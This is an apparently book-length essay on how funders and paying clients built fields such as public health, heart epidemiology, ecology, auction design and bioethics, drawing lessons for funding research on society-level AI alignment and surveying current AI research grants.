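From 1909 to 1914, the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller financed a campaign against hookworm in the southern United States. Its director, Wickliffe Rose, struggled to find competent staff because local officials had turned public health into a part-time job. He concluded that controlling disease in whole communities needed a profession separate from medicine, according to *Analysis of CEPH-accredited DrPH programs in the United States*.

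In October 1914 the General Education Board, one of Rockefeller's charities, held a meeting about founding a school. According to *The birth of public health education*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the meeting led to a request for a plan from Rose and William Welch, a former dean of medicine at Johns Hopkins University, who submitted the Welch–Rose report in 1915. Four universities competed for the money. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the board's surveyors admitted that Hopkins was "inferior" in some respects to Columbia, Harvard and Pennsylvania, which had better supporting departments and stronger city health departments nearby, but they chose Hopkins unanimously because its medical school had a small, full-time and well-led faculty.

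The Rockefeller Foundation gave $267,000 in 1916 for a new school of public health at Johns Hopkins, which within two years had the world's first academic department of epidemiology, according to the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health's *Our First Century*. The foundation made annual grants until 1922, when it gave the school an endowment of $6 million, according to Himetop, a website on the history of medicine. An endowment lets a school promise professors a career, which it can't do on yearly grants. By 1947 the foundation had given Hopkins $8 million. It had also spent more than $25 million on public health institutes around the world, including $2 million in London.

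The school prepared students for jobs in city and state health departments and on the foundation's own field staff, so the foundation was both a funder and an employer. Other benefits took decades. In 1946 the US Public Health Service picked Gilcin Meadors, a young doctor finishing a master's degree at Hopkins, to plan what became the most famous heart study in the world. In 1951 Hopkins lent the Epidemic Intelligence Service its first teachers. Other universities were slow to open schools of public health. *Establishing undergraduate public health education* counts only 12 in the United States by 1960, compared with 59 in 2017.

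The foundation's largest medical project had more mixed results. In 1915 it bought a college in Peking, which it hoped to make the equal of the Hopkins medical school, and it had the staff teach in English. Construction was first estimated at $1 million, but capital spending reached $8 million by 1921. The college produced 313 doctors between 1924 and 1943, while China needed 50,000 to have one for every 8,000 people, according to a League of Nations survey. Many of the 313 became leaders of Chinese medicine, so they had far more influence than most groups of that size. But few of them could have taught in Chinese, as most students needed, without first translating what they had learned. A new field may well need to train a small group of excellent people first, but those people need to be able to teach the next group cheaply.

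### Following five thousand people for decades

Heart and circulatory diseases caused 44% of American deaths by 1948. *New Public Health Laws* (1948), an official summary, describes research on them as limited and fragmentary, with too little money and too few scientists. Epidemiologists mostly studied infections, where the cause usually comes shortly before the illness. Heart disease develops over many years and has several causes, so epidemiologists needed to examine healthy people and wait to see who fell ill.

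Oppenheimer (2005), in *Becoming the Framingham Study 1947–1950*, shows that the study nearly took a different form. Meadors wanted to follow residents of one town but had no clear plan for analysing the results. David Rutstein, a Harvard professor whose support the Public Health Service needed, made testing diagnostic machines the first priority. Examinations of volunteers began in Framingham, Massachusetts, in October 1948. In 1949 the new National Heart Institute took over the study, made long-term follow-up the main aim and extended the study from 5–10 years to 20. Its statistician, Felix Moore, replaced the volunteers with a random sample of residents. Only 68.8% of the sample agreed to take part, so the team had to readmit some volunteers.

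US Congress' *National Heart Act* (1948) created the National Heart Institute and authorised research grants, fellowships and traineeships. It contains no sum for the Framingham Heart Study, which the Public Health Service had launched the year before. NIH's *The Framingham Heart Study* (2025) is therefore probably wrong in repeating the popular account that President Truman signed the act in June 1948 and allocated $500,000 to start the study. Mary Lasker, who campaigned for the act with her husband Albert, said in an oral history held by Columbia University Libraries (2006) that $175,000 of the first $500,000 went to states for their own programmes, $100,000 to teaching grants, and $75,000 each to research grants, trainees and administration. More than a third of the new money therefore paid for teaching and training. The regular health budget supplied about another $1.2 million for heart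 research. The Laskers had spent about $20,000 of their own money on the campaign, a small fraction of the research budget it helped obtain.

Framingham needed a patient funder because cases of heart disease accumulate slowly. Suppose one in 200 healthy middle-aged people develops heart disease each year. A three-year study of 5,000 people would find about 75 cases. Dividing these by sex, smoking and three levels of blood pressure would leave twelve groups with about six cases each, too few to compare. A twenty-year study would find several hundred cases.

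The Framingham study enrolled 5,209 people, and only 3% had dropped out after almost thirty years. Its staff kept waiting times short, thanked participants, and sent each person's results to their doctor. An article in 1961 popularised the term "risk factor", and the team's statisticians developed ways to analyse several such factors at once. In 1968 the study made large data tables free to outside researchers. NIH counts more than 3,500 articles based on the study's research by 2017.

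The choice of measurements also limited what researchers could learn. Moore left out occupation and psychological tension because he could not measure them reliably. Thomas Dawber, who ran the study from 1950, avoided questions that might upset participants, including those about income, social class and psychiatric problems. Researchers therefore learned much more about cholesterol than about work or poverty. People who build the first long-term record of AI use in public offices could make the same mistake by recording which software an office uses, because that is easy, but not whether anyone dares to overrule it.

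Federal money did not make the study entirely safe either. In the late 1960s, laboratory scientists at the National Institutes of Health, who doubted that epidemiology was useful, almost closed it. A coalition of scientists, doctors and companies saved it. Oppenheimer points out that by then heart disease epidemiology had enough allies to survive opposition that might have ended it in 1947.

### Fallout, forests and auctions

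The US Atomic Energy Commission, which made nuclear weapons, became an important early funder of ecology because it needed to know where radioactive material would go. Strontium from a bomb test, for example, falls on grass, and cows pass it to children in milk. In 1951 the commission began paying a group under Eugene Odum at the University of Georgia about $10,000 a year to study the land around a new weapons plant on the Savannah River.

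In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission sent Eugene Odum and his brother Howard to Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll where it tested nuclear bombs. They measured oxygen in the water before and after it crossed the coral reef. Plants release oxygen in daylight, and all living things on the reef use it day and night, so comparing day and night measurements let the brothers estimate how much the whole reef produced and consumed. They could then study the reef as one system without first tracing every fish and alga.

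The commission's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, hired the ecologist Stanley Auerbach in the same year. In 1962 his team injected radioactive caesium into tulip trees and followed it through the leaves, the litter on the ground, the insects and the soil. The isotopes that worried the commission were also excellent tracers, which ecologists used to measure how fast materials move through a forest. In the late 1960s the National Science Foundation, the federal agency for basic research, began spending tens of millions of dollars on large ecosystem studies. Auerbach, by then an experienced manager, led the one on eastern forests.

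This money came from an agency that also promoted nuclear power, which put scientists who found evidence of harm in an awkward position. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at one of the agency's laboratories, argued that the radiation doses it allowed could cause many thousands of cancer deaths a year. They later lost much of their staff and funding. The agency denied punishing them, and other scientists disputed their estimate, but the ecologists it paid must have known about the episode.

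Market designers had more disinterested patrons. The Office of Naval Research, a generous supporter of game theory after the Second World War, helped pay for Gale's work on the 1962 matching theorem. Around then, the National Science Foundation began to support Vernon Smith's experimental markets. Smith gave each student a card with the value or cost of an imaginary good and let them trade. Prices soon settled near the level theory predicted, even though each trader knew only what was on their own card.

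Both agencies also supported the theory of auctions that Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber published in 1982. Bidders for an oil field or a radio licence don't know exactly what it is worth, and the highest bidder may be the one who overestimated it most. Bidders who fear this mistake bid low. In an open auction they can learn from their rivals' bids, so they can safely offer more. Milgrom and Weber proved that, under their assumptions, a seller can expect at least as much from an open auction as from sealed bids. In 1984 Roth, another of the science foundation's grantees, showed that the clearing house for new American doctors had been using a procedure equivalent to Gale and Shapley's since the early 1950s, before anyone had proved the theorem.

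So when the US communications regulator had seven months to write auction rules, economists could offer it a theory and a laboratory method for testing designs. By then, twelve years had passed since the 1982 paper and more than thirty since Smith's first experiments. The grants were small, since theorists need little beyond salaries and students, and experimenters mainly need cash to pay their subjects. They were still easy to attack politically because nobody could point to a use for the research. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cutting the science foundation's social science programmes by about three-quarters. Congress made that cut smaller, but in the 1990s it drove federal money out of research on gun injuries.

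### What workshops, fellowships and centres can do

A funder needs to know how often such spending works, because the luckiest examples are easy to remember. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for lessons for the Open Philanthropy Project (a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving), which was deciding how to support research on risks from advanced AI. He found that funders had tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these often work. He also found that fields vary hugely in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events.

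He studied bioethics most closely. Until the 1960s American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics, but the American Medical Association left its principles for each doctor to interpret. Heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which government doctors left men with syphilis untreated, then raised questions that the profession mostly did not want to spend time on. Philosophers and theologians took up these questions. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, which ran workshops, hosted visiting scholars and published the leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University in 1971. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

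When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s, these people were available. A member of the Georgetown institute was the main author of the Belmont Report, which set out principles for research on human subjects. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984 about 84% did. Instructors needed a textbook, and they used one by bioethicists because doctors had not written one.

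Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists achieved this with $10–20 million over little more than a decade. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without them, but can't be sure. In the US, the grants paid for a group of experts when nobody else wanted the job. European doctors faced the same new machines and dilemmas, but their medical societies kept their authority, so bioethicists there had much less influence. The comparison suggests that grants alone do not explain the American result.

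Law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal rules, grew differently. Its most energetic organiser, Henry Manne, raised money for short courses that taught economics to law professors and judges. By 1990, about 40% of US federal judges had attended one. Conservative foundations also gave at least $4.45 million to programmes at leading law schools between 1985 and 1989, which put pressure on other schools to keep up. Manne had in effect trained the people who would use the field's findings, a group that funders can easily overlook if they think only about researchers. A comparable course on society-level alignment for auditors or administrative judges would be cheap, but there is currently little to teach in it.

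Two of the other cases, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, went badly. Cryonics preserves bodies at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build almost anything with tiny machines that place individual atoms. Advocates of both sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and spoke dismissively of scientists in the closest established fields. Those scientists resented the publicity and wrongly suspected that it brought in a lot of money.

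The scientists then kept the newcomers out. By one cryonicist's account, researchers who study living tissue at low temperatures changed their society's rules to exclude cryonicists and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. The large nanotechnology programme that the US government set up in 2003 mostly excluded Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea, and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

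Both fields may have stayed small because their central claims are doubtful, and Muehlhauser offers the hostility only as a plausible further cause. The warning still seems relevant to society-level alignment, which borders on political science, public administration and labour economics. Scholars in those subjects have long studied bureaucratic discretion and workers' bargaining power. They will probably be less helpful to a newcomer who publicly accuses them of missing the end of human influence than to one who asks how they would measure it.

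His method can't show how often field-building works, so his claim that such efforts "often work" is an informed judgement that can't be turned into a probability. He chose cases partly for their resemblance to AI risk research in 2016 and partly because good histories existed, and people write more histories of fields that succeeded. He examined only bioethics fairly thoroughly, skimmed many of the sources, and calls his impressions of the other fields even more likely to be mistaken. He also didn't compare his cases with similar fields that received no grants.

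In his account, supporters of neoliberalism, the free-market movement that gained power around 1980, invested for decades in academics and think tanks. Other movements have admired this patience, but the success may be hard to copy because the policies also benefited large companies and wealthy people, who could afford to keep paying. Society-level alignment has no such natural patrons, since the firms that profit most from automation gain little from measuring who loses influence.

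### A fixed share, and the price of a new topic

A funder who wants to start work on a neglected question can attach it to a large programme that already has money. The Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of human DNA, did this for ethical, legal and social research. In 1988, James Watson, who led the part run by the US National Institutes of Health, promised this research a share of the budget. The research programme began in 1990 with about 3%, and a 1993 law required at least 5%.

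The institutes' genome budget grew from about $60 million in 1990 to about $154 million in 1995. At five per cent of the budget, funding for social research could grow from about $3 million to $7.7 million without anyone arguing for it again. The money paid for studies of privacy, genetic testing, and discrimination by insurers and employers, and helped prepare for a 2008 federal law against genetic discrimination.

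The arrangement did less well at connecting research to decisions. Nobody had a duty to act on the findings, and a working group meant to give policy advice broke up in the later 1990s after disputes about its funding and independence. Critics also worried that scholars paid from the genome budget would hesitate to question the project. Reserving a fixed share of a host program's budget can protect a subject from neglect, but the amount falls when that budget falls, and the host program usually chooses who gets the money.

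Funders can instead announce a call for proposals on the topic they want. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated what this costs, using calls from the US National Institutes of Health that set money aside for particular subjects. He measured how similar the text of each call was to the earlier work of scientists who might apply, and how much more money it took to attract those whose work was less similar. He found that scientists needed a substantial increase in expected funding to change direction even slightly. Moving reduces the value of the equipment, students and reputations they have in their old subject. But the calls also attracted more productive scientists, and Myers thinks this may more than make up for the extra cost.

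Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. If 300 teams compete for 20 grants of £200,000, each has on average a one in fifteen chance and an expected sum of about £13,300. The time spent writing an application offsets some of that. A team already working close to the topic might accept those odds, but a political scientist who is secure in another subject probably would not. Five grants of £800,000 would cost the same £4 million and give each applicant the same expected sum, but the winners could afford to stay with the new topic for years. Myers studied biomedical scientists, whose laboratories are expensive to redirect, so changing topic may cost less for people who mostly need time and data.

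### What the AI money pays for

The figures in that example come from the UK's grants for systemic AI safety, launched in October 2024. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the first phase at £4 million and the whole fund at £8.5 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports more than 300 applications, a shortlist of 82, and 20 awards of up to £200,000, so interest in the subject evidently exceeded the available funding.

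Judging by their titles and summaries, about four of the 20 projects come close to society-level alignment. They study AI in local government decisions, judges' use of AI agents, the capacity of workers and unions to respond to risks at work, and the effect of automation on operators' skills. If each received the maximum grant, these four would receive £0.8 million in total. Others study related questions, such as hospital oversight or how AI agents cooperate, and several concern privacy or computer security. The institute expected results over twelve months, whereas Framingham's planners took more than two years to decide what to study.

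The same institute runs a larger fund, the Alignment Project, which reportedly has £27 million for 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. AI companies and private donors contribute to it. Most of its agenda is about making AI systems honest, controllable and faithful to their instructions, which is closer to intent alignment. If the fund copied the genome programme and reserved 5% for society-level questions, that share would be £1.35 million, more than the four systemic grants combined.

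American foundations have announced much bigger sums. Humanity AI (2026) is a $500 million, five-year programme whose ten founding partners include the Ford, MacArthur and Mellon foundations. It focuses on who has a say in how people build, govern and use AI, which is very close to the question of society-level alignment. In September 2026 it invited bids for a first $10 million of community-led work on education, labour and the arts. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers between $75,000 and $1 million for up to three years, but excludes projects that mainly do research, teach people to use AI or promote its adoption.

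A university team could not get this money just to count unreviewed decisions, but a union probably could if it counted them to bargain over an employer's software. The union's count would be useful, particularly if several unions used the same form, although the call does not require common measures. The open call is only 2% of the $500 million, so the rest could still support research.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI, has so far paid mostly for services in this area. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million, about $307,000 each, following a fund of the same size in 2025. Legal aid offices will try using AI to take on clients, a jazz workshop will make its concert archive searchable, and a newsroom in Hawaii is making the state legislature's records easier to search. The grants are unrestricted, so recipients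 need not use AI. Some recipients, especially the local newspapers, may well help people influence their governments, but the fund is not designed to find out whether they do, and it produces no method that another city could apply. In October 2025 the foundation also promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", which could include society-level work if its staff interpret the phrase broadly.

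Coefficient Giving, for which Muehlhauser wrote his report, is among the largest private funders of work on AI risk. In 2025 it offered $40 million for technical safety research, mainly on the behaviour of individual models. It also pays for policy research, which sometimes touches on the concentration of power. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a smaller nonprofit, offered up to $4 million for projects against AI-driven concentration of power. This was one of the few calls for proposals so closely related to society-level alignment.

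AI companies run their own funding programmes. In June 2025 Anthropic began its Economic Futures Program, which offers researchers up to $50,000 for studies of how AI affects work and the economy. A company can give researchers access to usage records that no foundation has, and small grants can quickly get outside economists to study them. But the company is also paying people to study the side effects of its main business, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. A grantee who needs the company's data again next year has some reason to soften criticism, even if nobody asks for a favourable answer.

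| Source of money | Announced sum | Main purpose | Research on people's influence over institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, systemic safety grants | Up to £4 million | Safe use of AI in services, workplaces and infrastructure | About four projects, at most £0.8 million |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, as reported | Making AI systems controllable and faithful to instructions | Little |
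| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Community influence over AI | None in the open call as research alone; the rest is undecided or unclear |
| OpenAI Foundation, community funds | $100 million over two rounds | Services, arts and journalism, often with AI | None as a stated purpose |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 technical call | $40 million | Safety of individual models | Little |
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 call | Up to $4 million | Opposing concentrated power | Some, alongside advocacy |
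| Anthropic, Economic Futures Program | Up to $50,000 a grant | Effects on work and the economy | Some, on neighbouring questions |

The announced sums total more than $650 million. Only about £1 million of that can confidently be counted as research on society-level alignment, though a generous count that included some of the work on concentrated power and the economy might reach several million. These rough figures leave out university salaries and ordinary research grants, whose recipients may be doing relevant work under the name of public administration or sociology. Even if the true figure is ten times higher, it is a small fraction of the announced total, and very little of it pays for training.

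Society-level alignment rates "partial" on the funding test, which is whether a researcher could spend five years on the question if the largest funder left. Money exists and several organisations could provide more, but a researcher who wanted five years of support would currently have to combine short grants, or describe the work as model safety to one funder and community action to the next.

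## Finding clients who pay for answers

A client needs advice on a particular case before a fixed date, whereas researchers funded by grants can usually choose their own question and answer it late. Afterwards, everyone can see how well the client's advice worked. Auction economists faced all of these conditions within a few months of August 1993, when Congress set the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) a deadline for auctioning radio licences.

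### Telephone companies hire auction theorists

Evan Kwerel, an economist at the FCC, had to draft the auction rules. In an interview with the Technology Policy Institute (2022), he recalled that he knew more about spectrum auctions than anyone else at the agency, though still not very much. In 1985 he had recommended selling licences simultaneously, because the value of one licence depends on which others the buyer holds, but he had no idea how to run such a sale. So the FCC's proposal of September 1993 borrowed from estate sales. For each band of frequencies, companies would first submit sealed bids for the whole country. The FCC would then auction the regional licences one at a time, and the highest national bid would win if it exceeded the sum of the highest regional bids.

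Kwerel's draft cited many academic papers on auctions, so telephone companies concluded that the FCC would take economics seriously, and they hired the leading experts. Pacific Bell hired Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, AirTouch hired Preston McAfee, and MCI hired Peter Cramton. When someone asked Kwerel who the FCC's own economist was, he said the matter was under negotiation, though he hadn't known the companies were hiring anyone. He went straight to his boss and then called around, but everyone he tried already had a client. McAfee suggested his co-author John McMillan, and the FCC hired him.

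Selling items one at a time makes it hard to bid for a combination. In *The Greatest Auction in History*, McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie describe a bidder who values two items at $1 each but at $3 as a pair. It might pay $2 for the first, hoping to get the second for $1. If the price of the second then rises to $2, the bidder should still pay, because completing the pair adds $2 in value. It has then spent $4 on a pair worth $3. A more cautious bidder would avoid this loss but probably win neither item. The companies also could not agree on an order of sale, because each wanted to see other prices before bidding on the licences it cared about most.

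Milgrom and Wilson proposed opening all the licences at once and selling them over many rounds. After each round, bidders see the highest bid on every licence and can raise it or switch to a cheaper one. The sale ends when nobody makes a new bid on anything. Under this design every bidder would rather wait and see what the others do, so Milgrom and Wilson added an activity rule. Under a 50% rule, a company that hopes to win twelve licences must have the highest bid, or make a new one, on at least six of them in every round. The requirement in the first auctions rose from about a third to two-thirds and then to 100%, so companies had to commit themselves gradually. McAfee had independently proposed a similar auction.

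Pacific Bell also paid for an experiment, described in Stanford University News Service's *FCC to try novel auction for selling personal communication licenses*. Students at the California Institute of Technology bid for imaginary licences, which they could resell to the experimenters at set prices, so the experimenters knew who valued the licences most. Under the FCC's proposal, the national bidder won 92% of the time when it valued the licences most, but also 53% of the time when the regional bidders together valued them more. Under the simultaneous design, it won 88% of the time in the first case and never in the second.

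The FCC adopted the simultaneous design in March 1994. It rejected all-or-nothing bids for packages of licences, which would have protected companies from ending up with only part of a network. Several economists wanted package bidding, but it would have been more complicated, and small bidders might have failed to combine against a large package bid.

### What the sales raised and what went wrong

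The first sale, in July 1994, lasted five days and raised $617 million from ten nationwide paging licences. Cramton, who had advised one of the bidders, reports in *Money Out of Thin Air* that everyone viewed it as a huge success. Thirty regional paging licences brought in about $393 million later that year. Similar licences sold for similar prices, which suggests that bidders switched between them as the designers had intended. A third sale, of 99 mobile telephone licences, closed in March 1995 at about $7 billion. According to *Auctioning the Airwaves*, Congress's budget office had forecast $1.3–5.7 billion and the White House's had forecast $12.6 billion.

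Real bidders also did things that no theorem covered. In the first auction, they placed bids in a booth, identified only by number. *How to Do Things with Experimental Economics* (Guala, 2007) repeats Cramton's account that companies already holding the highest bid went into the booth and pretended to bid, to hide which number was theirs. Other bidders could tell, because the assistant crossed the room to fetch a printed confirmation only after a real bid. The FCC then let everyone ask for a confirmation, but the staff folded the sheet differently for a real bid.

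A more expensive failure came in 1996, when the FCC reserved a set of licences for smaller companies and let them pay in instalments. One of them, NextWave, bid about $4.7 billion, could not pay, and went bankrupt. Litigation then kept much of the spectrum idle for years. The FCC stopped offering instalments in 1997. In Europe, Klemperer (2002) blamed poor design for the "fiascoes" in Italy and Switzerland. A few days before these auctions, analysts and officials had predicted revenue of more than 400 euros per inhabitant. Switzerland had only four bidders left for its four licences and raised about 20 euros per inhabitant, compared with about 650 in Britain.

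Disciplines seldom get such clear feedback, and it changed what auction theorists worked on. In *Auction Research Evolving*, Milgrom (2021) divides his career into eras. In the first, he tried to understand existing auction rules. The FCC's decision began the second, in which he designed new ones. In 1995 he, Wilson, McAfee, McMillan, Cramton and others set up a consultancy, Market Design Inc. The FCC remained a client and has since held more than a hundred spectrum auctions, which have raised over $200 billion.

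### New doctors, pupils and kidneys

The other well-known cases of market design had clients with much less money. The National Resident Matching Program, a nonprofit funded by fees from applicants and hospitals, assigns new American doctors to hospitals. In 1995 it asked Alvin Roth to design a new procedure and compare it with the old one. Medical students had begun to suspect that the existing procedure favoured hospitals and that applicants might do better by misreporting their preferences.

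Theory supported their suspicion. Suppose Ann prefers City Hospital and Ben prefers County, but City would rather have Ben and County Ann. If hospitals make the offers, City offers its post to Ben and County to Ann, and both accept because neither has another offer. If applicants apply first, Ann goes to City and Ben to County. Both results are stable because in each case one side has its first choices and would refuse any swap. The old procedure essentially let the hospitals make the offers.

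Roth worked with Elliott Peranson, who ran the matching software, to replace it with one based on applicants' proposals. This changed very few placements, as their tests on old preference lists had shown. They also found that hardly any applicants could gain by misreporting their preferences. Couples who wanted two jobs in the same city were a harder problem, because a stable result may not exist when the market includes couples. Roth had no theorem for how often that would happen, but his team found a stable result for every year it tested. The program first used the new procedure in 1998. Explaining why large markets with couples nearly always have a stable result became a research topic.

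New York's education department contacted Roth in 2003 about its high schools. More than 90,000 pupils a year applied to up to five schools each, and schools made their own offers. Some pupils held on to several offers while others had none. About 30,000 ended up at a school they had not listed. Roth, Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Parag Pathak helped the department introduce a procedure in which pupils could list twelve schools and received a single offer. In its first year, only about 3,000 pupils ended up at a school they had not listed. The department had to place pupils every year, so it continued to fund the system from its own budget.

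The drop from 30,000 to 3,000 partly reflects the longer lists. A later study by Abdulkadiroğlu, Nikhil Agarwal and Pathak (2017) estimated how much pupils valued the schools they got. The new system achieved about 80% of the possible improvement over sending everyone to a neighbourhood school. Coordinating the offers mattered more than any further refinement of the algorithm. The largest gains went to the kinds of pupil the old system had most often left without a place.

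In kidney exchange the economists had to find the client themselves. Many patients have a relative who is willing to give a kidney but has the wrong blood or tissue type, and US law forbids buying a kidney. Two such patients can swap donors. Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver worked out how to organise swaps among many patient-donor pairs and sent their paper to transplant surgeons. One surgeon, Francis Delmonico, responded, and in 2004 they helped start an exchange in New England. The surgeons knew of constraints the economists had missed. One was that teams usually operated on all the patients in a swap at once, so that no donor could back out after their relative had received a kidney. A swap between four pairs would need eight operating theatres, so the economists redesigned the procedure around swaps between two or three pairs.

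Kidney exchange has a clear measure of success, the number of transplants, and the main payers save money when it succeeds because a transplant costs less than years of dialysis. Even so, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) found that hospitals arranged most exchanges internally, because each hospital bore the cost of joining a national pool while much of the benefit went to other hospitals' patients. They estimated that fixing this problem could increase the number of exchange transplants by 30–63%.

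### Why companies employ ecologists and epidemiologists

Environmental consultants have clients mostly because of the law. A company can't get a permit to build a pipeline unless it knows which wetlands the pipeline would cross. Engineering firms that had tested soil for foundations hired biologists and archaeologists so they could write environmental impact statements.

Liability created another large group of clients. Under a 1980 law, the current owner of contaminated land may have to pay to clean it up, even if someone else contaminated it. A harm to people living nearby therefore also became a possible cost to one identifiable buyer. In 1986 Congress added a defence for buyers who had made "all appropriate inquiries" before buying. Buyers and their banks wanted to know what counted as appropriate, and in 1993 a standards body published a procedure for checking old maps, public records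 and the site itself. A junior consultant can learn the procedure quickly, two firms should reach similar conclusions about the same petrol station, and the next sale brings another job.

Epidemiologists have a wider mix of employers. Health departments need them to respond to outbreaks and to decide where to send nurses or vaccines. Life insurers wanted to know whom to charge more. By 1925, American insurers had used pooled records to link high blood pressure with early death, more than twenty years before the Framingham study began. But insurers had little interest in why blood pressure rose or what would lower it, and their records covered only people who could afford a policy.

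Drug makers employ epidemiologists partly because regulators can require them to follow patients after a medicine goes on sale. But a company has reasons to interpret ambiguous results in its product's favor, as Merck did with its painkiller Vioxx. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, an older drug. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. In 2004 an official at the US drug regulator and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group, reported a higher risk with Vioxx in the records of 1.4 million Kaiser patients. Merck withdrew the drug that September, after another of its own trials confirmed the danger. Kaiser had to decide which painkillers to pay for, so it had as much reason as Merck to study Vioxx and less reason to want it found safe.

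### When clients choose the questions

The historian of economics Edward Nik-Khah thinks the usual story of the spectrum auctions leaves out how much the telephone companies' money mattered. In *A tale of two auctions* (2008), he used the FCC's archives to argue that commercial funding determined both how much economists took part and what they did. He calls the participants' own accounts boastful about the results and "strangely demure" about how those results came about. In 2007, he and Philip Mirowski had argued that the companies hired theorists to support rules that suited them, and that the final design resulted more from the contest between those interests than from game theory.

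McAfee and colleagues anticipate this criticism, writing that academic economists were generally unwilling to defend a client's aims when these conflicted with the public interest, and that the economists moved the debate away from what the companies wanted. Kwerel also admires the economists, but he remembers them having all sorts of views "in representing their particular client's interests." In *Getting the FCC auctions straight* (2006), Guala replied to Nik-Khah that theory and experiments did help to establish that one design was better than its rivals.

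The Pacific Bell experiment fits both accounts. It found that the government's proposal favoured national bidders, which is what Pacific Bell, a regional company, would have wanted to show. But the finding may well have been right. The other companies had economists who could attack a bad argument, and the FCC had McMillan to judge between them. Client money probably influenced which questions were studied more than it biased the answers. No bidder would have paid for research into how to make bidders compete harder for customers after the auction, although an auction can raise more money by leaving consumers with fewer companies to choose from. That left the question to the FCC, which limited how much spectrum a company could hold in one area.

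This protection is weaker when the experts work together outside the auction. *FCC incentive auctions* (2012) reports that the FCC itself hired Milgrom and two Stanford colleagues in 2012 to help design an auction that would buy airwaves from television stations and resell them to mobile companies. Private equity firms bought stations beforehand, and some made large profits when the auction ended in 2017. An owner of several stations could withhold one to raise the price of the others. ProMarket's *Was the 2017 FCC Spectrum Auction a Success or a Disappointing Failure* (2020) reports that the economist Glen Weyl blamed the auction's design and pointed to ties between its designers and the investors' advisers. Cramton had advised one of the investors, and Lawrence Ausubel's company had worked for the FCC. A follow-up by ProMarket found academic and business ties between Cramton and Ausubel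 but apparently none between Cramton and Milgrom, although Guala lists all three as principals of Market Design Inc. Such ties don't prove wrongdoing, but in a field this small a client can struggle to find an expert who has never worked with the other side's experts.

Tobacco companies went much further. In 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, they set up a committee to fund research, which became the Council for Tobacco Research. Over four decades it spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of its grants supported competent work on genetics, viruses or the basic biology of cancer. Few grantees studied what cigarettes do to people, but the grants let the companies say they were investigating whether smoking caused cancer.

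Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles about passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The quality of the articles did not explain the difference. The companies may have picked reviewers who already agreed with them rather than paid anyone to change their mind, but readers of the literature would have been misled either way.

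### Separating the payment from the choice

The Health Effects Institute was an attempt to take carmakers' money without this problem. The EPA and the vehicle industry founded it in 1980, and each supplies about half of its core budget. Neither picks the researchers. One committee of scientists commissions the studies, a second committee that had no part in them reviews the results, and the institute publishes the studies and the reviews, whatever they find. It takes no position on what the EPA should do.

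The institute has published results that were awkward for each of its funders. A large study of American cities had estimated that daily deaths rose by 0.41% for every extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air. In 2002 the researchers discovered that a default setting in their statistical software had distorted the figure. The next year the institute published new analyses that lowered the estimate to about 0.21%, at a time when the EPA was relying on this kind of evidence. The institute's confirmation of the 1995 air pollution study was awkward for the carmakers.

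There is no estimate of how much difference the institute's structure made, because we can't observe how air pollution policy would have developed without it. The institute also had favourable conditions, since the EPA was going to regulate vehicles in any case and both funders preferred a trusted answer to endless argument. Other industries have copied the outward form. In 1988 three tobacco companies set up the Center for Indoor Air Research, which had outside scientific reviewers. But company executives could also approve projects themselves, and Barnes and Bero found that the projects executives approved this way were more likely to support the industry's position on passive smoking.

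A field experiment in India gives better evidence that the method of payment matters. Polluting factories in the state of Gujarat had to be audited every year by a private firm that they chose and paid themselves. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator on 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent someone to repeat a sample of the measurements. Under the ordinary system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Many of the auditing firms worked under both systems, so their skill can't explain the difference. But the experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

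### Who would buy an answer about AI and society

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms to pay for yearly audits. The first reports came out in late 2024, many of them by the big accountancy firms. The platforms choose and pay their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did. These audits cover elections and public debate, so they come closer to society-level alignment than tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But a platform only has to decide how to satisfy the regulator, and it gains nothing from an auditor who looks for problems beyond what the law requires. A written finding that people rely too heavily on the product could also be used against it in a lawsuit.

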